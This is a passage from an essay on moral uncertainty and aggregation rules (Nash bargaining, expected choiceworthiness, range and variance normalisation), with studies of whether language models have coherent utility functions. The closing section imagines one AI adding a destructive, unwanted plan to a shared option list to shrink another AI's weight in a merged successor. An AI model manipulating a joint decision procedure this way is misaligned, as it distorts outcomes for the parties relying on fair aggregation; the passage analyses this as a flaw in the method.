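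Another limit is that the Nash outcome may tie with other options for the highest weighted sum. If each AI's utility were its share of the time, equal power would lead to an even split and equal weights. Every possible split would then have the same weighted sum, so a successor that knew only the weights would have no reason to carry out the split its parents had agreed.

Other bargaining rules can lead to different weights. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced Nash's condition about unavailable options with the requirement that, roughly, a party never lose out when the available options improve from its point of view. Under their rule, each party gains the same fraction of the most it could have gained from any deal the other would accept. With the utilities in the last row of the table, the first AI gets about 0.62 of the time instead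 of 0.67, and the weights become 0.81 to 1. The difference is small, but the parents would have to choose a rule before they could build anything, and each would prefer the one that favours it.

### Do AI systems have utility functions?

This kind of merger requires agents to have utility functions, and in forum discussions one critic doubted that AIs would have them in a usable form. Even if an AI behaved like a utility maximiser, its function might be buried somewhere in a neural network and hard to formalise. Dai replied that the AIs might only need to isolate the parts of their networks that encode their values, then optimise a weighted average of the outputs. He also argued that AIs without utility functions could still negotiate and build a successor whose values were a compromise, perhaps a little like two people raising a child. Harsanyi's theorem would not apply in that case, because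 there would be no utility functions to weight.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utility functions in 23 language models. They showed the models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. They asked each question in both orders and fitted a utility function, with some random noise, to the answers. The fit was better for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Larger models also came closer to valuing gambles at their expected utility, as Harsanyi's theorem requires.

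These utility functions also became more similar as the models grew, so two large models might have less to bargain over than the theorem-proving and forecasting AIs. The functions partly predicted the models' answers outside the forced choices too. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

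Later work on gambles and economic choices gives qualified support. According to *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), leading reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, choose among gambles almost as a risk-neutral utility maximiser would, while conversational models are much less predictable. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models mostly satisfy the axioms of utility theory, but the position of an option in the list affects their choices. Adding a third option can also change how they choose between the first two. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) studied the cultural values that researchers attribute to models and warn that such survey results may reflect the design of the questions instead of anything stable in the model. Mazeika and colleagues guard against one such effect by averaging over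 the order of the options, but averaging can also hide an inconsistency.

Even a consistent set of answers may not describe what a model works towards. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utility functions to seven models, and these predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome went with which entry preferred the entry with the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

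The models were capable of better work, since judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time when the prompt urged the models to make an effort. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they didn't ignore the prize altogether, because the quality of their work fell when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful. This result matters more for a merger than the occasional cycle. Two models could agree on a weighted sum of their stated preferences and build a successor to maximise it, and that successor might pursue something neither had worked towards. Still, companies train these models to do good work whoever benefits, and an AI trained to pursue its own long-term goals might behave differently.

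Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, question whether a model has a single set of preferences. They gave seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, repeated choices between pairs of items. One set came from the Moral Machine experiment, in which a runaway car must hit one of two people. Their test is stricter than counting cycles. If a model picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, then under any single ranking with independent random noise it should pick x over z at least as often as it made either of those choices. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule more than such noise could explain. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice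 the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of several consistent rankings, which often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. They call such a model a "parliament of thoughts". But one ranking was enough to fit Gemma 4 31B's choices in the moral dilemmas, and several models' choices required more than one even for comparing the populations of American cities, where inconsistency comes from confusion about facts rather than a conflict of values. They also admit that their method cannot fully distinguish several rankings from one ranking with correlated errors.

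If they are right about the moral dilemmas, some models would each count as several parties in a merger, and Harsanyi's first assumption would fail for them. In the fitted mixture, a model answers each question by drawing one of its rankings at random, with fixed probabilities, and following it. This is closer to the lottery that Bostrom's delegates believe in than to a weighted sum, because only one ranking determines each answer.

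## Can rival values be measured on one scale?

Bostrom's blog post on the moral parliament includes a puzzle about population. Suppose someone is unsure whether total happiness matters (the total view) or average happiness does (the average view). What should they do if an act would add 5 units to total happiness but lower average happiness by 2?

Such a case could arise on an island of four people. Each has a happiness level of 15, so the total is 60 and the average is 15. If a couple have a child whose level would be 5, the total rises to 65 and the average falls to 13. Suppose the couple have a credence of 0.4 in the total view and 0.6 in the average view. If they use these numbers without rescaling them, MEC favours having the child, because 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.8. As with the donor's table, though, they could just as well multiply one theory's numbers by ten. If they do this for the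 average view, the sum is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 20 = −10, and MEC favours not having the child.

Let k be the number of units on the total view that count as much as one unit on the average view, and let c be the couple's credence in the total view. MEC favours having the child if

5c > 2k(1 − c)

They need a credence of at least 0.29 in the total view if k is 1, and at least 0.8 if k is 10. Other values of k would put the threshold anywhere between 0 and 1. The weighted sum has no definite value until something fixes k, and philosophers disagree about whether anything does.

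### The sceptics

Gracely (1996), in *On the noncomparability of judgments made by different ethical theories*, argues that ethical systems are such different ways of seeing the moral world that we cannot validly compare how strongly they support or oppose an act. He concludes that people should act on the most defensible system. Gustafsson and Torpman also stressed the problem in 2014, when they defended "my favourite theory". But sceptics about such comparisons don't have to accept that rule, because Gustafsson later argued against it without comparing units across theories.

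Hedden argues that nothing in the total view or the average view determines k. Whatever value the couple choose, the total view will start to outweigh the average view at some size of population increase, and he thinks any such point is arbitrary. He also considers Jacob Ross's proposal to work backwards from judgements about rational choice. Suppose a diner is torn between Peter Singer's view of animals and a traditional one. On Ross's proposal, saying that the choice between veal and a vegetarian wrap is a hundred times as important on Singer's view as on the traditional one means, among other things, that she should order the wrap if her credence in Singer's view is above about 0.01. Stefan Riedener has proved that if such judgements obey the usual axioms, there are numbers for each theory that fit them.

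Hedden compares this proof to Harsanyi's theorem, which guarantees that weights exist, though nobody can find them without knowing the group's preferences. The couple would similarly need to know what to do before they could work out k. Hedden says he has few intuitions about such cases. People with firm intuitions about some cases could still use the method to reach judgments about other cases, but it would not help anyone starting from credences alone.

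Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, argues that, on extremely minimal definitions of a moral theory, expected choiceworthiness is undefined and every theory of decision-making under moral uncertainty has pathological results. If he is right, the problem affects "my favourite theory" and the moral parliament as well as MEC, so it is no reason to prefer Gracely's advice.

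The best evidence against the sceptics is that people seem to make these comparisons all the time. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Laura, who used to think that stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong and now thinks it is outrageous. She is comparing two moral views, and the comparison seems meaningful. A sceptic could reply that stealing has only moved down Laura's ranking of acts. But a change in rank cannot explain why people seem to have a reason to avoid factory-farmed chicken if they think eating it is probably fine but might be gravely wrong. That reason depends on how much is at stake on each view. The argument relies on the intuition in favour of caution, which Hedden rejects.

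### Common ground

The donor's theories look easier to compare than the couple's. They differ only over whether animals count, so human welfare presumably has the same value on both. Suppose malaria nets (A) do 10 units of good on either theory and don't affect animals. The exchange rate then depends on how much good the hen campaign (C) does compared with the nets under the all-animals theory.

If the campaign (C) does four times as much good as the nets (A), it is worth 40 on that theory. The veterinary service (B) is worth 31, because it sits seven tenths of the way from A to C in the original table. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, MEC gives A 10, B 17.2 and C 16, so the donor funds the veterinary service. If the campaign does eleven times as much good as the nets, C is worth 110 and B is worth 80. MEC then gives C 44 and B 36.8, so the donor funds the campaign. The two options tie when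 the campaign does five times as much good as the nets, and above that the donor funds the campaign.

Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, defends this approach with the case of Clara, who is sure that pleasure is good in itself but unsure whether beauty is too. He measures pleasure in "hedons" and defines an "aestheton" as the amount of beauty that is worth one hedon if beauty matters. If p is Clara's credence that only pleasure matters, an option's expected value is

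EV = hedons + (1 − p) × aesthetons

With p at 0.6, a concert hall that provides 10 hedons and 20 aesthetons scores 18 and beats a fairground that provides 15 hedons and no beauty. Clara can even compare a theory on which only pleasure matters with one on which only knowledge matters, as long as she also has some credence in a theory on which both matter, with a set rate between them.

Tarsney admits that this works only if pleasure has the same kind and degree of value on each theory. Clara might think that pleasure has objective value if it is the only good, but that otherwise morality is just the pursuit of whatever people happen to value. She would then have no obvious reason to treat a hedon as equally important on both theories.

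The couple on the island face a different difficulty, because k depends on how many people exist. On both of their views, making the existing people happier is an improvement. Making all four people one unit happier adds 4 to the total and 1 to the average, so matching the two views on that improvement sets k at 4. After the child is born there are five people, and the same method sets k at 5. Hedden finds this contradiction in an early proposal by Sepielli, who later abandoned the proposal. The couple could fix k by choosing one population size as the standard, but MacAskill and colleagues find it hard to see how that choice could avoid being arbitrary.

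Comparing theories through the values they share can also lead to a contradiction. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, a person divides her credence among three theories. On the first, a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge; on the second, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty; and on the third, a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure. If each good has the same value on every theory where it appears, one unit of pleasure is worth two units of pleasure. Tarsney replies that the person is irrational if she has no belief that explains why a good is worth more on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues object that this assumes a good has the same value across theories unless something explains a difference, which the sceptic denies.

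Tarsney claims only that comparison is possible in some cases, and that this is enough to stop the problem from being a general objection to moral hedging. That seems right, since the donor can use common ground even though the couple apparently can't.

### A scale that all theories share

MacAskill and colleagues defend a more ambitious answer, starting with an example. Sophie believes that her family's welfare matters more than that of strangers, then comes to think that everyone's welfare matters equally. She might now give her family only the weight she used to give strangers, or she might give strangers the weight she used to give her family. Both views rank every option in the same way, but everyone's welfare matters more on the second view. If these really are two different views, a moral theory includes more than its ranking of options and gambles.

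MacAskill and colleagues compare choiceworthiness to mass. Some philosophers think that facts about mass are fundamentally facts about relations between objects, such as one being heavier than another. Others think that each object has a mass of its own, so everything in the universe could have been twice as massive. MacAskill and colleagues take the second view of choiceworthiness. They hold that each option has some amount of it, and that we can compare these amounts across theories because they are of the same kind whichever theory is true.

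Sepielli has suggested using blame as the common scale, so that two wrongs would be equally serious if they deserved equal blame. Hedden points out that theories can differ about blame for unrelated reasons. For example, nobody might deserve blame on one theory because nobody has the right kind of free will.

The comparison with mass gives the couple a reason to think k has a true value, but not a way to find it. MacAskill and colleagues say that people should spread their credence over versions of each theory with different stakes, using intuitions and arguments as they would elsewhere in ethics. But even precise credences can leave the verdict open. Suppose the couple are evenly divided between the total and average views and think k is equally likely to be 1 or 10. If they treat the stakes on the total view as known, the gain is 5 and the loss is either 2 or 20, with a mean of 11. Under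 MEC, they should then not have the child, because 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 11 = −3. If they treat the stakes on the average view as known, the loss is 2 and the gain is either 5 or 0.5, with a mean of 2.75. Under MEC, they should then have the child, because 0.5 × 2.75 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.375.

If there is a universal scale, there is a fact about which view's stakes are uncertain. But it is hard to see what evidence the couple could have about it, because doubling all of a theory's stakes doesn't change how it ranks the options.

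### Using the shape of each theory

Structural accounts avoid this search for evidence by setting the exchange rate between theories from the pattern of values each theory assigns to the options. One method, which Ted Lockhart proposed for each choice a person faces, gives the worst option 0 and the best 1 on every theory. Another makes the variance of the values equal across theories. Lockhart compared his rule to counting every voter equally, however strongly they feel.

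The couple have only two options, so Lockhart's rule gives each view one unit at stake, and the choice follows the view with more credence. They wouldn't have the child, however large or small the gain or loss. Hedden imagines creating ten billion people on another planet, each less happy than the average person on Earth by at most the discomfort of a hangnail. Lockhart's rule again gives the total and average views equal stakes. Hedden, a sceptic, claims only that we have no reason to rule out the total view having more at stake here.

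The rule also changes how much the donor must think human lives matter. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, animals count half as much as humans on the all-animals theory. A world of 100 humans scores 100 on both theories. Adding 800 animals raises the score to 500 on the all-animals theory but leaves it at 100 on the human-only theory. Equalising the ranges shrinks the 500 to 100, so the 100 humans are worth only 20 on the all-animals theory. Anyone who took animals seriously would have to believe that, if animals count, each human life matters only a fifth as much as it otherwise would.

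MacAskill and colleagues also describe Meursault, who stops believing in the value of art, then of other people's good, and finally of his own happiness. On a structural account, each loss makes whatever he still values more important, until he loses his last value and nothing matters. These examples are convincing objections if structural accounts are meant to measure how much is at stake on each theory. They are less damaging to someone who uses the same calculation to treat theories fairly when they can't be compared, as MacAskill and colleagues do with variance.

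### Rankings and absolute prohibitions

Some theories may only rank options, so they provide no numbers to rescale. MacAskill and colleagues would apply the Borda rule, a voting method that gives each option points according to its place in the ranking. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* objects that such points add information the theory doesn't contain. In the paper's example, someone can give $5,000 to a malaria charity, give $4,999, or bomb a school. If these options get 2, 1 and 0 points, the one-dollar difference between the gifts counts as much as the difference between the smaller gift and the bombing. But a bare ranking also seems absurd, because it doesn't make the bombing *much* worse than either gift. The paper suggests that it may never be rational to give such a theory any credence.

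According to the paper, it is more plausible that some theories assign a range of values, just as the most accurate answer to a question about Chile's latitude is a range. These theories create a problem that a common unit wouldn't solve. Suppose a person is choosing between acts A and B and divides her credence evenly between two theories. Two sets of numbers fit each theory equally well, one giving A a high score and the other a low score. If we pair high with high and low with low, A's expected score is 4.5 with the high sets and 0 with the low sets, while B's is 1 and 2 respectively. If we pair each theory's high set with the other's low set, A's score is 2.5 or 2 and B's is 1.5 either way. One common rule permits any act that has the highest expected score on at least one combined set of numbers. B is therefore permissible with the first pairing but not with the second, and neither theory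 determines which pairing to use.

If a theory absolutely prohibits an act, the natural value to give that act is minus infinity. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99 per cent sure of utilitarianism and has 1 per cent credence in a theory on which lying is always wrong. One per cent of minus infinity is still minus infinity, so under MEC he should let the ten die. But he should also have some tiny credence in a theory on which letting them die is absolutely wrong. Both options then have an expected value of minus infinity, so MEC cannot rank them.

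MacAskill and colleagues offer a partial solution, which depends on which value the two theories are assumed to share. If saving a life has the same value on both, the lie is infinitely bad on the absolutist theory. If a lie is instead equally bad on both, saving lives only breaks ties on the absolutist theory, while on utilitarianism the ten lives far outweigh the lie. On their figures, Doug should then lie as long as his credence in this second version of utilitarianism is at least one ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism. Most people would want that answer, but a tiny credence still determines what he should do.

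Tarsney looks for common ground in how absolutists handle uncertainty about facts. His example is David, who thinks an absolute duty binds him whenever its conditions are more than 50 per cent likely to be met, so he must do what he thinks he probably promised to do. David could apply the same threshold to doubts about which duties exist, without ever assigning a numerical value to a broken promise.

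### A bargain without a common unit

Two people also lack a common unit, but Hedden thinks they may still be easier to compare than theories. If two patients undergo the same painful procedure, protest equally loudly and show similar brain activity, their shared biology gives us a reason to treat them as suffering equally. He doubts that we have a similar basis for comparing moral theories. The theorem-proving and forecasting AIs seem closer to the theories, since there is no obvious way to compare a missed proof for one with a bad forecast for the other.

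The AIs can bargain anyway, because the Nash solution doesn't depend on the units they use. But it also doesn't reflect who has more at stake. Suppose two patients have to divide one dose of painkiller. One is in agony and the other has a mild headache, and each patient's utility rises in proportion to their share. If they have equal power and neither gets anything without a deal, the Nash solution is half each. Multiplying the first patient's utilities by a hundred to reflect the agony doesn't change the split.

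Stakes affect the bargain when a party can compare them with its other stakes. In Greaves's example, each theory's delegates gave up something worth 1 unit to gain something worth 19, with both values measured on that theory's own scale.

In the donor's parliament, if the delegates expect a lottery when they fail to agree, the Nash solution is the veterinary service, whether the hen campaign does four times or eleven times as much good as the nets. In both cases, the all-animals scores for A, B and C become 0, 7 and 10 when put on a scale from 0 to 10. Under MEC, with human welfare as the common ground, the donor would fund the veterinary service in the first case and the hen campaign in the second. Bargaining therefore leaves out something she knows, unless the sceptics are right that the common ground isn't real, in which case bargaining is a reasonable way to decide without it.

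The AIs can sign a deal without settling this question, because each only has to check that it does better with the deal than without it. But the donor isn't a party to her parliament's bargain. If more really is at stake under one theory, she has a reason to care, even if none of the delegates does.

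## Does equalising variance give each side an equal say?

The donor may not know how much is at stake on each moral theory, but she can still try to give equal influence to theories in which she has equal credence. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord call this the principle of equal say and argue that the best way to follow it is to equalise the variance of the theories' scores.

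The variance of a set of scores is their average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation, σ, is its square root. Under variance normalisation, the donor divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation over a set of options, multiplies by her credence in the theory and adds the results:

V(X) = Σ cᵢ × uᵢ(X) / σᵢ

For the four options in the donor's table, σ is 3.74 on the human-only theory and 3.64 on the all-animals theory. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the malaria nets (A) score 1.60, the veterinary service (B) 2.05, the hen campaign (C) 1.10 and the wasteful service (D) 1.51, so she funds the veterinary service. Multiplying the all-animals column by ten doesn't change these totals, because it also multiplies that theory's σ by ten. When she used MEC without rescaling, the same change led her to fund the hen campaign.

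Cotton-Barratt and colleagues worry that other ways of setting the scale favour one side. Someone who matches the total and average views on worlds with one inhabitant will follow the total view in almost every real decision about population, even if she has little credence in it. If she matches them on worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, she will almost always follow the average view.

A critic can reply that a theory on which little is at stake should have little influence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. They think it can still help someone who cannot compare her theories, or who wants to stop high-stakes theories from dominating. Fairness is easier to invoke between people than between theories. For example, a group might scale down the preferences of a "utility monster", a member whose preferences are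 so strong that they would otherwise settle every decision.

### Range, max-mean and mean-min

Lockhart's rule equalises the range, the gap between a theory's best and worst scores. Sepielli asked why Lockhart didn't equalise the gap between the best score and the mean, a method now called max-mean. The economist Amartya Sen had earlier mentioned a rule for comparing people that amounts to equalising the gap between the mean and the worst score, or mean-min. Both were arguing that the choice of method is arbitrary.

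Max-mean does have a natural meaning, because the gap between a theory's highest and mean scores is how much better its favourite option is than one picked at random. But it treats mirror-image theories differently. Suppose one theory gives nine options a score of 10 and a tenth option 0, while another gives the nine options 0 and the tenth 10. The gap is 1 for the first theory and 9 for the second, so after max-mean normalisation the difference between the tenth option and the rest is nine times as large on the first theory as on the second. Mean-min has the opposite bias. The two theories have the same variance and the same range, so normalising by either treats them alike.

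Equalising the range goes wrong when one theory sorts nearly every option into two classes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine someone with 99 per cent credence in a version of utilitarianism whose best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony. She has 1 per cent credence in a theory on which every lie is absolutely wrong. If she equalises the ranges over all possible options, a lie on the second theory counts for as much as the whole difference between those two outcomes on the first. She then shouldn't lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even if her credence in the second theory were only one in a hundred million.

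This is a strong objection to equalising the range over all possible options. But Lockhart equalised it separately for each choice, and his rule would follow the 99 per cent in the door case. The set of options used can therefore matter as much as the statistic being equalised.

### Two arguments for variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues first measure a theory's say by its distance from indifference. An indifferent theory gives every option the same score, so it has no effect on the decision. With two options, each theory can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its two scores, and the indifferent theories form a diagonal line. If a theory scores the options −4 and 1, the nearest indifferent theory scores both −1.5. For n options, the straight-line distance from a theory to the nearest indifferent one is √n times the standard deviation of its scores, so theories at equal distances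 have equal variances.

The conclusion depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If distance is instead the sum of the differences on each option, equal say means equalising the average distance from the median. If it is the largest single difference, equal say means equalising the range. Straight-line distance makes the geometry tidy by treating all directions alike, but it is hard to see why that tidiness should determine how much influence a theory has. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues grant that this argument alone doesn't establish that variance is the right quantity to equalise. They think it rules out max-mean and mean-min, but not Lockhart's range.

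Their second argument, which adapts the idea of voting power, is better because it concerns influence directly. Suppose a person slightly increases her credence in a theory. This can change her decision only if two options are nearly tied. The chance that she switches from one option to another is proportional to how much better the second is on that theory. Her gain on that theory if she switches is this same difference, so the expected gain is proportional to its square. The average squared difference over all pairs of options is twice the variance, so when theories have equal variances, the same small increase in credence produces the same expected gain on each.

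If we count only the chance of changing the decision, and not how much is gained by changing it, the argument supports equalising the average absolute difference between options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to count the gain, since on utilitarianism preventing a million deaths matters far more than preventing a pinprick. That seems right. But the proof also assumes near-total ignorance about the other theories, so that every option is equally likely to be in the lead before the extra credence is added. People usually know more than that about the theories they take seriously.

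### A grant that nobody wants

An example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt shows why this ignorance matters. Abdullah runs a grant programme and receives four applications: cash transfers to poor communities, leaflets promoting veganism, eradication of a local disease that mostly affects humans but also harms some animals, and migraine research that would inject rats with an enormous number of randomly chosen chemicals. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt score the applications under two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. The last two columns of the table assume that Abdullah has equal credence in both.

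| Application | All-species score | Humans-only score | Total without a4 | Total with a4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1, cash transfers | 10 | 10 | 2.34 | 1.23 |
| a2, leaflets | 20 | 0 | 2.45 | 0.35 |
| a3, disease eradication | 15 | 9 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| a4, rat experiments | −50 | 0 | – | −0.88 |

With only the first three applications, the standard deviations are √(50/3) = 4.08 on the all-species theory and √(60.67/3) = 4.50 on the humans-only theory. Disease eradication scores 0.5 × 15/4.08 + 0.5 × 9/4.50 = 2.84 and wins. Adding the rat experiments raises the standard deviations to √(3218.75/4) = 28.37 and √(90.75/4) = 4.76. Disease eradication now scores 0.5 × 15/28.37 + 0.5 × 9/4.76 = 1.21, and the cash transfers win with 1.23.

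Choosing disease eradication over cash transfers gains 5 points on the all-species theory and loses 1 on the humans-only theory. At equal credence, variance normalisation therefore favours disease eradication as long as the standard deviation of the all-species scores is less than five times that of the humans-only scores. Including the rat experiments raises the ratio of the standard deviations from 0.91 to 5.96, so variance normalisation switches to cash transfers. Range normalisation also switches, because the ratio of the ranges rises from 1 to 7. Max-mean still favours disease eradication, but it switches too if the rat experiments score −100 on the all-species theory.

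The all-species theory has lost influence because it strongly opposes the rat experiments, which had no chance of winning. In the voting-power argument, the large gap between the rat experiments and everything else counts as influence because any option might be in the lead. But Abdullah knows that neither theory supports the rat experiments, so opposing them gives the all-species theory no real influence over his decision.

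One repair is to measure variance only over the Pareto frontier. This excludes the rat experiments, which are worse than disease eradication on both theories, and MEC then favours disease eradication again. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this puts MEC with variance normalisation roughly on a par with Nash bargaining here. If the disagreement point depends on the worst available scores, bargaining needs a similar repair, because an unwanted option can shift that point.

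The frontier repair is fragile, though, because a bad option returns to the frontier if a theory with even a small credence favours it, as Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. Suppose Abdullah has 1 per cent credence in a theory on which only migraine research matters, and divides the rest equally between the other two. The rat experiments are now on the frontier and the cash transfers win, although the new theory ranks cash transfers and disease eradication equally. A losing option can also change the winner without a third theory. If the fourth application scored 21 on the all-species theory and −50 on the humans-only theory, it would be on the frontier, and Abdullah would fund the leaflets.

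Measuring variance separately for each choice can also make a person's choices cyclic. Suppose someone has credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in three theories. The first ranks Z above Y above X, the second X above Z above Y, and the third Y above X above Z. When only two options are available, the side with more credence wins, as it did for the couple on the island under Lockhart's rule, so she chooses Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use this example against every method that rescales theories within a single choice. Limiting the calculation to the frontier doesn't help, because both options in each pair are already on it.

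Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer a broad method, measuring variance across all the choices a person might face. This sets one lasting exchange rate between theories, so it avoids the circularity. It also allows a choice to have higher stakes on one theory than on another. For example, a lie can be a minor matter for a utilitarian and a grave one for a follower of Kant, even though each theory has the same influence overall.

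The broad method needs a measure, a rule for how much each possible option counts. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use a person's fundamental prior, the probabilities she would give to facing different options before having any evidence. If she used her current probabilities instead, the exchange rate would shift as she learned more, and she might choose an option knowing that she would later wish she hadn't.

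Suppose Abdullah's measure covers only the four applications, with equal weight on the three that somebody wants. Disease eradication wins if the rat experiments have less than about 15 per cent of the total weight, and cash transfers win if the rat experiments have more. It is hard to see why his choice between two good grants should depend on how likely he once thought someone was to propose the rat experiments. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt similarly object that an unwanted option shouldn't affect the choice by being in the set of all possible options either.

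The broad method is also very hard to use, because nobody knows where disease eradication falls among all possible acts on either theory. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this because they aim to say which choice is correct, and leave open what procedure people should follow. But people want a rule for moral uncertainty because they have to make decisions.

For two people, the method also needs a shared set of probabilities over options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that combining people's preferences already requires shared probabilities, which Harsanyi's theorem also assumes. This is a fair reply, but they don't specify whose probabilities the two people should use.

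### Learning agents under moral uncertainty

Ecoffet and Lehman applied these ideas to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. They replaced the reward with choiceworthiness scores from utilitarianism and a duty-based theory and compared two voting rules.

In Nash voting, the researchers trained a separate network for each theory. Each network had a budget to spend on votes for or against the actions, and the agent took the action with the highest total after weighting the votes by credence. In variance voting, the networks couldn't vote tactically because the program calculated the votes. It took each action's expected score under each theory, divided it by the theory's standard deviation and multiplied it by the theory's credence.

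The test environments were small grids based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people (from 1 to 10) unless the agent intervenes. In the classic version, the agent can switch the trolley to a track with one person on it. Switching scores −1 on both theories, while doing nothing scores −X on utilitarianism and 0 on the duty-based theory. Under Nash voting, the theory with more credence determined the action however many people were in danger, because each network put its whole voting budget on its preferred action. When an episode included two trolley problems and the stakes of the second were unknown, the networks kept some of their budgets for it, and the stakes began to affect the decision. Under variance voting, the agent switched more readily as X grew, even with only one problem per episode.

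Variance voting could respond to the stakes because Ecoffet and Lehman averaged the variance over the situations the agent met, which is a version of the broad method. If we treat each episode as one choice between switching and doing nothing, the utilitarian difference between the actions is X − 1, which has a root mean square of 5.2 when X is spread evenly from 1 to 10. The duty-based difference is always 1. At equal credence, an agent should therefore switch when X is above 6.2. If X had ranged from 1 to 100 in training, the threshold would be 58. The two theories would be the same in both cases, so the range of X that the designers chose would determine how many lives outweigh the duty.

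In another version, the agent could push a large man onto the track, switch the trolley towards two people or do nothing. Pushing the man was best under utilitarianism, but under the duty-based theory it was worst and doing nothing was best. The agent almost never took the middle course of switching under Nash voting, but often did under variance voting when its credences in the two theories were close.

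Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the classic version, with scores of −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on the duty-based theory. The agent never chose it, but under variance voting its presence often changed the choice from switching to doing nothing. Variance voting had the same fault in the grant-making case. Adding the action did not affect the choice under Nash voting.

Another problem is that an agent's choices affect which situations it meets, and so affect the variances. Ecoffet and Lehman constructed an example with two theories at equal credence in which taking either action produces variances that favour the other. An agent that always takes the winning action would switch between the two forever. They suggest that choosing at random between the actions might stop the switching, but they didn't test this.

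They rejected a lottery in which each theory decides with a probability equal to its credence. If a theory with a credence of 0.1 per cent favoured shutting down the internet forever, an agent that held a lottery at every step would almost certainly shut it down eventually.

These experiments illustrate how the rules work but give little evidence of how common the problems would be. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each version once, and Nash voting was often unstable. Where training didn't settle, they showed the result they judged closest to a stable outcome.

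### Later work in machine ethics

More recent work on machine ethics has mostly looked at other parts of the problem. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) rank theories by priority instead of giving them credences. Their planner compares the possible outcomes of different plans. An outcome of plan A is an objection to plan B if, under some theory, it is better than an outcome of B and A was also expected to do better than B. The planner chooses the plan with the fewest objections, weighted by probability, and a higher-ranked theory can block objections from a lower one.

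In a test of the method, Hal is a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. One theory counted only Hal's survival and the other only Carla's. When the theories had equal rank, the planner chose a plan with expected scores of −8.93 for Hal and −1.10 for Carla, the same as when Hal's theory ranked first. When Carla's ranked first, the scores were −10.21 and 0. The method needs no exchange rate between the theories, but in this case equal rank didn't lead to a compromise.

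Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, keep MEC but let the credence in a theory vary from one action to another. They imagine a robot in a burning hospital that can save either a store of scarce insulin or an unconscious patient. The robot may not have time to predict the consequences of saving the insulin, so they would lower its credence in utilitarianism when it assesses that action. They prove that MEC can then recommend an action that every theory ranks below another. In one example, saving the insulin scores 1 on the first theory and 4 on the second, while saving the patient scores 0 and 3. The credences in the two theories are 0.6 and 0.4 for the insulin but 0.13 and 0.87 for the patient, so MEC recommends saving the patient, with a total of 2.61 against 2.2.

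Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. But the example also depends on an arbitrary choice of zero point. Subtracting 3 from both of the second theory's scores changes nothing about that theory, but the totals then become 1 for the insulin and 0 for the patient. Ordinary MEC doesn't have this problem because each theory has the same credence for every option. Szabo and Modgil set aside how to assign the scores, but when credences vary by action, the robot's choice can depend on that assignment even if the theories agree.

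Two other recent papers also leave open how to set the scale. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) favours giving a learning agent several ethical reward functions instead of one "true ethical utility function", because separate functions can represent different moral reasons. The agent would still need some way to trade them off. *MET* (2026) includes a prompt that offers language models five ways to handle moral uncertainty, including maximising expected value and comparing theories without a single metric, but it has no instructions for putting the theories on one scale.

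### Equal say for AIs of unequal power

For the theorem-proving and forecasting AIs, an equal say would mean dividing each utility function by its standard deviation and adding the results. Over plans A to D, this makes the two AIs' weights almost equal, and the successor chooses plan B.

Unlike moral theories, the AIs could manipulate the list of options. Suppose the forecasting AI proposes plan E, which would destroy all the theorem-proving AI's proofs. It scores −50 for the theorem-proving AI and 0 for the forecasting AI. Neither wants it, but adding it to the list raises the theorem-proving AI's standard deviation from 3.74 to 22.65. That AI's weight falls to about a sixth of the forecasting AI's, and the successor uses every machine for forecasts. Measuring variance over the Pareto frontier would exclude this version of plan E. But if plan E scored 11 for the forecasting AI, slightly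 more than that AI's previous favourite, it would be on the frontier and the successor would still choose forecasts.

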